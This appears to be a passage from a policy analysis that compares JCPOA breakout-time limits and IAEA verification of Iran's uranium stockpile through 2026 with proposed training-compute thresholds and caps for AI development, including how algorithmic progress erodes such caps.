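Breakout time is useful in negotiations because it converts different kinds of concession into one unit. Under the JCPOA limits, adding either 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent or about 700 IR-1 centrifuges would have shortened breakout by about five weeks. Negotiators can then judge whether to accept a larger stockpile in return for fewer centrifuges. An error in the assumed performance of the IR-1 would change the estimated breakout time but would hardly affect how many centrifuges are equivalent to a given amount of uranium. Breakout time is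 therefore more reliable for comparing two proposals than for estimating how many days a breakout would take.

Breakout time also suits the problem governments thought they had. The scholarly article *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (2024) describes the Iran case as fundamentally a problem of timing: how soon Iran could cross the nuclear threshold, and what others could do to slow it. Even some who warned against relying on the measure wanted to keep it. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iran Negotiations Cannot be Based on “Breakout” Alone*, Laicie Heeley and Robert Gard wanted negotiators to weigh it together with monitoring and the US military's ability to respond. Davenport and Masterson called the limits on breakout "a critical component" of the JCPOA.

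Breakout time can still show how the same limits become less effective as Iran's capabilities improve. *Coming Up Short*, a May 2026 blog post by someone who has co-written with the Iran specialist Nate Swanson, uses a rough model that first reproduces the JCPOA's one-year breakout time. It assumes that Iran would add two groups of IR-1 centrifuges a month during a breakout, and gets nine months of enrichment plus time to rearrange the plant. (It treats the 300-kilogram allowance as a mass of uranium, when it is a mass of UF6. Correcting that adds about a month.) If Iran instead installs its better centrifuges at the pace it reached in 2025, under the same limits, the model's estimate falls to four to five months.

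The model gives a breakout time of six to seven months even if Iran starts with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium. This assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly. After two wars and five years of reduced monitoring, nobody outside Iran knows whether that is true. If it is, no cap on declared uranium or installed centrifuges can restore the one-year breakout time that the JCPOA provided, and a new agreement would have to include ways to find and limit stored centrifuges and the workshops that make them.

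## Checking the numbers and responding to a breach: Iran from 2016 to 2026

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors measured the amount and enrichment level of Iran's uranium, and analysts used those measurements to estimate breakout time. Analysts still use the last measurements, which are almost eighteen months old, because Iran has not let the inspectors back to check them.

### How inspectors establish the numbers

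Inspectors start from the state's own declarations. The government gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and an account of the uranium in it, and reports changes as material moves. For any period, the account should satisfy a simple equation:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is almost never exactly zero, because all measurements have some error. For an enrichment plant, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 percent of the material handled. The 5,060 centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed Iran could process nearly 9 tonnes of natural uranium a year. That much uranium contains about 63 kilograms of uranium-235, so the uncertainty would be little more than 100 grams. For a plant that fuels fifty large power reactors, it would be about 160 kilograms, or two significant quantities of LEU. Bookkeeping is therefore much better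 at revealing a diversion from a small plant than from a large one.

Inspectors weigh the cylinders of UF6 and hold a radiation detector against the steel to get a quick reading of the enrichment level. This works because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy. Laboratory analysis of a sample is more exact but can take weeks. Under the JCPOA the IAEA also attached monitors to the pipes at Natanz that measured enrichment continuously.

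Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. Opening a sealed cylinder or door leaves a trace even if someone closes it again, though the seal does not prevent the opening. Cameras show whether anyone has moved equipment or brought in undeclared containers.

Environmental swipes can reveal enrichment that the operator has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for microscopic uranium particles and measure the enrichment of each one. In January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow and found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them. Swipes from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, though Iran had declared only 60 percent. Iran blamed a brief fluctuation during the change, and the IAEA later said that its findings were not inconsistent with that explanation. Swipes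 can show what level of enrichment was reached, but they reveal little about how much material was made.

How often inspectors have to repeat these checks depends on the material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for HEU and separated plutonium, three months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel, and a year for LEU and natural uranium. Even one month is too long for a stock of 60 percent uranium, since a state might need less than a week to enrich enough of it for a weapon. The JCPOA let inspectors into Natanz and Fordow every day if they asked.

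Ordinary safeguards also set no cap on enrichment. A state may enrich to 60 percent under its safeguards agreement if it declares the material and lets the IAEA check it. The JCPOA set the caps, and the IAEA's role was to report whether Iran kept to them.

### Continuity of knowledge

An earlier measurement still holds as long as the seals and recordings show no interference. The IAEA calls this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge."

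Inspectors can repair a break in the chain for a cylinder of uranium by weighing and sampling the cylinder again, if they can find it. A break at a centrifuge workshop is much harder to repair, because centrifuges made in the meantime could be anywhere.

Iran caused a break of the second kind in February 2021, when it ended the JCPOA's extra monitoring. The cameras in its workshops kept running for a while, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA wrote that it could provide no information on how many centrifuges Iran now has. To rebuild the record, inspectors would need Iran to declare every centrifuge it has made since 2021. They could then compare the declaration with workshop logs, deliveries of raw material and any surviving recordings, but Iran would be supplying most of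 that evidence.

In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran went back to an older rule, which normally requires a state to submit a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA says that Iran had no right to do this, and that Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities under its type of safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified rule. In the same month Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites.

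### Six years of measured breaches

For the first two years of the JCPOA, the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the caps on enrichment level, stockpile and centrifuges. Iran twice went slightly over a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and both times shipped the excess abroad. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the caps for another year while it pressed the European governments to make up for its lost trade, then began to exceed the caps in steps.

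| Date | Iran's step | What had happened before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile passes 300 kg of UF6, then enrichment passes 3.67% | A year of renewed American sanctions |
| November 2019 | Enrichment resumes at Fordow | No relief from the sanctions |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% | The killing of a leading nuclear scientist, and a law passed in response |
| February 2021 | JCPOA monitoring ends | A deadline in the same law |
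| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | Sabotage at Natanz |
| June 2022 | 27 cameras removed | A censure by the IAEA's board |
| December 2024 | Much faster production of 60% uranium | Another censure |
| 12 June 2025 | A new enrichment plant declared at Isfahan | A formal finding of non-compliance |

On 1 July 2019, the day Iran announced that it had exceeded the stockpile limit, inspectors verified that it had 205 kilograms of uranium against an allowance of 202.8. They verified the higher enrichment level a week later. The IAEA also tracked Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which grew from 43 kilograms in the spring of 2022 to 182 in the autumn of 2024 and 409 in May 2025.

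Detection was easy partly because Iran announced most of the steps in advance, so the record is weaker evidence of how well inspectors would detect a breach that a government was trying to hide. Before the 2025 strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service, American and IAEA officials were confident that they would detect a rush to build a bomb, whether at declared plants or secret ones. As far as anyone has shown, Iran never attempted one, so that confidence was not tested.

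The third column of the table shows a problem with making inspectors' access part of a bargain. When other governments censured Iran or someone attacked its programme, Iran often cut back monitoring as well as enriching more, which tended to leave inspectors knowing less about the next breach.

### The agreed response and the one that came first

The JCPOA included a remedy for a serious breach, known as snapback. Any party could complain to the UN Security Council, and the UN restrictions the agreement had lifted would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the restrictions back alone, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

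The remedy took six years to take effect. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but most of the Council said that a country that had left the agreement could not invoke it. Britain, France and Germany, which still could, started the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020 but held back from snapback while they tried to revive the deal. They triggered it in August 2025, less than two months before their right expired, and the restrictions returned at the end of September. By then Iran's breakout time had been weeks or less for more than three years.

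The design of snapback helps to explain the delay. It restored all the restrictions together and could be used only once, so it was too severe a response to an excess of 2 kilograms in 2019. None of Iran's later steps stood out from the one before, and after each the Europeans could reasonably think that using snapback would end the talks and that waiting a little longer would do little harm. A drafter could avoid this by setting smaller penalties for smaller breaches and specifying in advance the level or amount that triggers each one.

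On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, for the first time in almost twenty years. The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, and Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over them. It was not based on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA had measured and ordinary safeguards do not forbid. Israel began bombing the next day, before snapback took effect, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

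According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence had concluded earlier that year that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said that in June 2025 his agency had no information pointing to a systematic programme to build one. Israel's government argued that Iran was nonetheless too close to a bomb to leave alone. The dispute was over what Iran meant to do with its stockpile, whose size hardly anyone questioned, and how much risk others should accept while they found out.

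### How the response ended the measurement

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, in Cairo, Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about the stockpile.

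In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out that material had been diverted. Iran answered that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It had a practical reason to be wary, since Israel might learn the uranium's location from what Iran told inspectors and bomb it. But Iran's safeguards agreement has no exception for such a risk, and the IAEA insists that a state cannot suspend the agreement.

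The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva, and the IAEA stopped its work a second time. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, but between the attack and early June inspectors got into only the three reactor units at Bushehr, one operating and two under construction.

The reinstated UN resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, a stricter limit than the JCPOA set. The IAEA cannot tell whether Iran is complying. American and Iranian officials have said in 2026 that Iran has not resumed enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service, but no inspector has confirmed this.

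### The stockpile today

The most recent figures describe the stockpile as it was on 13 June 2025, counted in kilograms of uranium:

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| UF6 enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| UF6 enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| UF6 enriched up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| UF6 enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 kg |
| Total | 9,874.9 kg |

The total is almost fifty times what the JCPOA allowed. The figures combine inspectors' measurements with Iran's declarations and an estimate based on how the plants had been running. Of the 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, the IAEA had verified 432.9. The other 8 kilograms equal about a week's production at that spring's rate.

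The figure is a very good record of that day but a much less useful guide to what inspectors should find now, because some containers may have been damaged or buried. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent makes one significant quantity. If Iran dug out the stock and inspectors counted only 400 kilograms, nearly one significant quantity would be missing. Inspectors would have to work out whether it had leaked into the rubble or someone had taken it.

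Most of the 60 percent material is probably intact but out of reach underground, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, published in June 2026. Grossi said in March that the IAEA believed a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Araghchi said the same month that the enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had "no plan" to recover it. In February the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in satellite images, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

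Isfahan may also hold an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Iran later said the plant had been attacked, without saying whether it contained uranium. In November 2026 the IAEA told its member states that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether nuclear material was inside, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the same tunnels as the uranium. If it is intact and has working centrifuges, Iran could have both the centrifuges and the uranium to feed them in one place underground.

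### The June memorandum and the talks since

A ceasefire took hold on 8 April 2026, and on 17 June the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides left how to deal with the enriched uranium to later talks but set a minimum of "down-blending on site under the supervision of the IAEA", according to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). Down-blending dilutes enriched uranium with less enriched uranium. In exchange, the United States promised to end all its sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The memorandum left Iran's future enrichment to the final deal.

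Andrea Stricker of FDD told Fortune (2026) that dilution is reversible and an unnecessary extra step if the aim is to export or destroy the material. The Arms Control Association calls it a safe and effective option to dig out the uranium under IAEA supervision and dilute it inside Iran. Iran could enrich the material again, as Stricker says, but dilution to reactor level would multiply the remaining work about thirteenfold, giving inspectors at the plants months to notice. Dilution is therefore much more useful if inspectors return and can count the centrifuges.

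The negotiators had 60 days to reach a final agreement. According to Araghchi, fighting resumed within about two weeks of the signing. The deadline passed on 17 August without a deal. By the autumn the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

In early November, a senior Iranian official said that Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026)). The demands include compensation for war damage and an end to the blockade and sanctions. Qatar meanwhile proposed a two-day exchange to get talks started (Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026)). On the first day, the United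 States would lift the blockade and release some frozen funds, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. On the second day, Iran would reopen the strait. Talks on the stockpile would follow. That order makes sense because negotiators cannot sensibly agree on how much uranium Iran must give up or dilute until someone has counted it.

A few days later, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that the two sides might soon agree to limit enrichment to 3.67 percent, the JCPOA's level, under a plan by Qatar and Pakistan. The report relied on the broadcaster Al Arabiya, which cited unnamed sources, so it should be treated as unconfirmed. By 21 November, Al Arabiya's own English service was reporting a stalemate, in which Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not enrich again (Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled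 over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026)). That demand would rule out enrichment even to 3.67 percent.

Even if both sides accepted that level, they would still have to decide what to do with the existing uranium. In 2015 Iran sent most of its stock to Russia. Araghchi now rules out sending the 60 percent material abroad, as does the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting it at home to 3.67 percent would add 8.8 tonnes to the 6 tonnes enriched to up to 5 percent that Iran had before the strikes. Returning to the enrichment cap without a way to remove or use up this material would restore only one of Iran's limits.

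On 1 December a Qatari official said efforts to revive the talks were continuing despite an impasse of several months, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). In an interview that Iran's state news agency quoted on 6 December, Araghchi said Iran was ready to negotiate if the United States was sincere, and also ready for another war (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)).

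### Did the limits work?

Supporters of the JCPOA say the limits worked until the United States abandoned them. The sequence of events supports this view. Iran kept to the main caps for more than three years, including a year after the American withdrawal, and every breach of those caps came after the sanctions returned. If both sides had stayed in the agreement, the caps on enrichment level and stockpile would still be in force, and Iran would not have been allowed to produce any of its 60 percent uranium.

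Critics say the limits only postponed the problem. Iran kept its centrifuges and its engineers, and within two years of its first breach it was enriching to 60 percent, a level it had never reached before the agreement. The cap on working centrifuges was due to expire in January 2026 anyway. On this view, the American withdrawal brought forward a crisis that would have come when the limits expired.

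The two accounts conflict less than their advocates suggest. The first is about whether Iran obeyed the caps while they applied, and the evidence that it did is strong. The second is about what Iran would have done once the caps expired, which nobody can now find out. The critics are right that the agreement gave Iran time and left its knowledge in place, but bombing has the same weakness. By American estimates, Iran was about as far from a weapon in May 2026 as it had been under the JCPOA. But the United States could no longer check the uranium part of such an estimate against inspectors' measurements from the plants, as it could in 2016.

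## Training compute as the AI counterpart of enrichment level

Governments rarely disputed what "60 percent" enrichment meant, even when they disagreed about Iran's plans for its uranium. A similar limit for AI would require an equally clear quantity. The usual choice is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

### The analogy with enrichment

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which is then enriched into LEU or HEU. Factories turn raw materials into AI chips, which are then used to train a model below or above some level of ability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor both. They differ in one respect, because uranium flows through the centrifuges, while chips stay in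 place and process data. A footnote therefore pairs the chip with the centrifuge and the data centre with the enrichment plant, which makes training the counterpart of enrichment.

They find the analogy encouraging because governments have more or less managed the risks of enrichment for decades, but they admit it has several limits. Unlike enriched uranium, a capable model has many possible uses. Chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. The most serious limit is that a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can skip the training and run the model with far less computing power than training it took. A state that obtains information about weapon design, by contrast, still has most of the work ahead of it.

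Another mismatch, just as important to a drafter, is that an inspector can measure enrichment level by sampling a cylinder of unknown origin but cannot measure training compute by examining a finished model. The model's file reveals the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, mostly weights) but not how much data the developer trained it on. In this respect training compute is closer to separative work, which also measures effort. But the separative work required to make a given product is fixed for a given feed and tails, while the compute required for a given ability has been falling every year.

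### Counting the operations

A language model processes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual way of counting. For each token it reads, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

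Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula ignores the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which is relatively small when the passages are short.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a good example. By the company's account, it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the smaller number belongs in the formula:

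6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the same model's training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eighteen times as much. A legal text therefore has to define what it counts, just as the JCPOA had to specify whether its 300-kilogram limit meant uranium or UF6.

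Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, training compute includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any search that changes the model's parameters. The treaty also has a rule for arithmetic of different precision, so that a developer cannot shrink the total by switching to faster, less precise operations.

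An inspector can check the total a second way, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity that does useful work. The two totals should roughly agree, just as an enrichment plant's records should roughly match the inspectors' measurements. Nobody makes this comparison for regulators yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

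### Triggers in present law

The training-compute thresholds now in law trigger obligations for developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used the same threshold in their own laws on the most advanced models.

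A fixed compute trigger goes out of date for two reasons, and they call for opposite changes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the most advanced models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so more models cross a given trigger each year. That is a reason to raise it, and Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended moving the EU's trigger to 10^26 FLOP. Meanwhile, better methods make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable than earlier models trained with the same compute, which is a reason to lower it. Regulators would have to raise the trigger to single out the few most advanced developers, but lower it to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability.

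The AI Act allows its compute threshold to be changed but contains no formula for doing so. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to review such thresholds at least once a year. Some error in a trigger is tolerable between reviews, because a developer covered unnecessarily only has to do some extra work. An error in a cap is more serious, because it either forbids something harmless or permits something dangerous.

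### Proposed caps

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce their treaty. It has three lines:

| Line | Effect above the line |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, for any training run | Forbidden |
| 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Forbidden |
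| 10^22 FLOP, for any training run | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |

The proposal sets the main cap slightly below the compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. Models below this level were expected to be safe with the methods of that time, and the cap leaves a margin for better methods. The second limit covers the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these were open, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could forbid heavy modifications.

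The lowest line is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years at full speed to reach 10^24. Monitoring the runs between the two lines would also show inspectors how fast methods were improving despite the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to cap ability itself, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they chose computing resources as "an available proxy". One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty shows that rival powers can agree on a number, but it does not help with choosing one for AI, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

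Other drafters have reportedly set the cap higher, at 10^25 FLOP in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) and at 10^27 in plans by Miotti and colleagues (2025) and by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025). A cap of 10^24 would forbid training runs of a size that several developers have already completed. A cap of 10^25 would still allow a run like DeepSeek-V3's but nothing near the largest runs of 2025, which probably passed 10^26. A cap of 10^27 would have allowed even those runs and prevented only further growth.

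Part of the thousandfold difference therefore reflects how much AI each drafter is willing to give up. Hafstad made a similar trade-off when he picked 20 percent for uranium, but he had the Los Alamos data and a physical floor near 5 percent to guide him. Even the dispute over HALEU is only between 12 and 20 percent. For AI, there is no known amount of training compute below which dangerous ability is impossible, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows where the danger starts.

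The nearest thing to a law that connects compute with results is an equation for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the common form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers find E and the other constants by fitting the equation to experiments. The equation predicts loss well within one family of models, but it differs from a physical law in that its constants change with better methods or cleaner data, and in that loss is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Skill at a particular task may stay flat for a long time and then jump while the loss falls smoothly.

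### How fast the line erodes

Suppose that the compute needed to reach some ability falls by a factor r each year. After t years:

Compute needed = compute needed today / r^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln r years. If r is 3, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 after about two years. If r is 60, the same fall takes about seven months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the slower rate with a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 but would have required only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips of the same speed also get cheaper by roughly a factor of 1.3 a year, so the cost falls faster than the compute.

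The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the main stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate. It takes a score on a combined index of AI tests, finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier one, and fits a line through them. Repeating this for different scores gave a median rate of 16× per year and a weighted average of about 60×. With other evidence included, the expected rate for the following year was about 20×, with a range from 2× to 200×.

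This catch-up rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, including through learning from the earlier model's output. It is the more relevant rate for a treaty because a cap has to stop latecomers as well as pioneers, but it is also less certain. In the discussion under the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one commenter gave several reasons for thinking the headline figure was an overestimate, but agreed that 3 per year was too low.

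Ho has since moved away from his threefold estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, the research group where he works, he guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. He says the guess could easily change. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed, which excludes much of what the other estimates include.

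| Fall per year | Source of the estimate | Time for 10^25 FLOP to become 10^24 | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 10^22 |
| 20 times | MIRI, expected rate | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | MIRI, highest result | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

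At Ho's rate of a tenfold drop per year, training that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take 10^22 FLOP in three years. Sixteen H100s could complete that training in a week, and it would no longer require approval under MIRI's treaty.

The estimates differ so much because the evidence is thin. Many companies do not publish their training compute. Tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers can seldom follow one measure of ability for long. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. He reports a critic's argument that, without this assumption, the growth rate could be up to nine times slower. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and his co-authors estimated that, when training compute stays fixed, ability rises by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their own scale, with a median of about 0.4.

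The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91 percent of the gains it measured to the transformer, a new network design, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help large runs much more than small ones. According to Epoch AI, in one comparison with an older design, the transformer cut the compute required by a factor of 6 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from building larger models, and a cap that kept runs small would slow the progress that weakens it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. They also left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for a large part of recent progress.

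Even the slowest of these rates would be a problem that uranium does not have.

### Ability that training compute does not count

A developer can also make a model more capable without a large training run, or with one that starts from somebody else's work. One way is to use more compute for inference. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can match a model that took more compute to train. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take 10^24 with enough inference, but does not report a measurement. The EU's trigger, like the revoked American one, excludes inference compute.

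Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Fine-tuning adds skills to an existing model with a small fraction of the compute used in its original training. By contrast, a stock of HEU cannot reduce the work a neighbouring plant must do to enrich its own uranium.

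These methods have already let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI was short of time and competitors were gaining on it, so it put its effort into post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by training FLOP would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, however.

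Anyone who uses extra inference to avoid a cap must repeat the extra computation every time the model is used, which distillation and fine-tuning don't require. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and a treaty might already be monitoring those.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's summary, she called them shortsighted because they assume a stable relation between training compute and risk, which in her view the evidence does not support. More compute does not always mean more risk, and much of a system's ability depends on how people use the model after training. Most later findings on inference and catch-up progress support her.

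Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that compute is only a first filter. A regulator can estimate it before a training run begins, which no test of ability allows, and use the estimate to decide which models to examine more closely. Ansari accepts this argument for triggers, provided other checks follow. It is a good answer to the GPT-5 case, because a filter that ranks two models wrongly still works if it catches both. The argument is much weaker for a cap, because a run below the cap goes ahead, and if the resulting model is dangerous, the closer examination comes too late.

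A second reply is that governments can lower the threshold as methods improve. MIRI's treaty would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. A fixed schedule would be more predictable, but someone has to choose the rate. If methods improve by a factor of 2 a year, the low end of Ho's range, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after three years. At the high end, a factor of 50, it would have to fall to about 10^19, which a single H100 can perform in under three hours.

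A falling cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight plans for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden facilities would fail first as the threshold dropped, because smaller facilities look like ordinary buildings and more people can afford them. Lowering the cap also does not affect models that developers trained legally the year before.

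The third reply is to slow the erosion by restricting research. Scher and colleagues consider this unavoidable, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady yearly fall in the compute required. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut that requirement by a factor of seven, about two years' progress at once. They also worry that some quite different approach to AI might need far less compute than present methods. Their treaty would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and would limit larger training runs to methods on an approved list. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

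A cap on compute would not by itself stop improvements in training methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 algorithmic improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments took. About half would have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. A quarter took almost no compute. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so they understate the compute the research required, but researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less.

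This result and the finding that most progress depends on large runs can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The inventors of the transformer worked on a machine with eight chips, and the gain from their invention grew as others built larger models with it. A cap would let researchers find new methods while keeping them from getting the full benefit. But if someone broke the treaty, they could use all the accumulated methods in their first large run.

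The JCPOA is a partial precedent for restricting AI research, since it limited research on advanced centrifuges. Inspectors can watch centrifuge research because engineers have to build and spin real machines, whereas a small team can develop a better training method on ordinary equipment. A better training method also reduces the work required, while a better centrifuge only gets through it faster. Barnett adds in a 2026 paper that interviews with researchers would become much less useful once AI systems could do the research. He also thinks that governments could not hold back AI progress for more than a few months without some restriction on research.

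### Loss as a replacement for FLOP

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should instead compare their models by pre-training loss and use it in shared safety standards (Pachocki 2026). Developers would agree on levels of loss and promise not to go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He published OpenAI's figures as a start, and Anthropic followed with its own in December.

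Loss has two advantages over FLOP as the basis of a limit. It falls with better training methods as well as with more compute, so progress in pre-training would not weaken the limit. It is also a property of the model, as enrichment level is a property of uranium, so an inspector with access to the pre-trained model could measure its loss on a chosen text without knowing how the developer had trained it.

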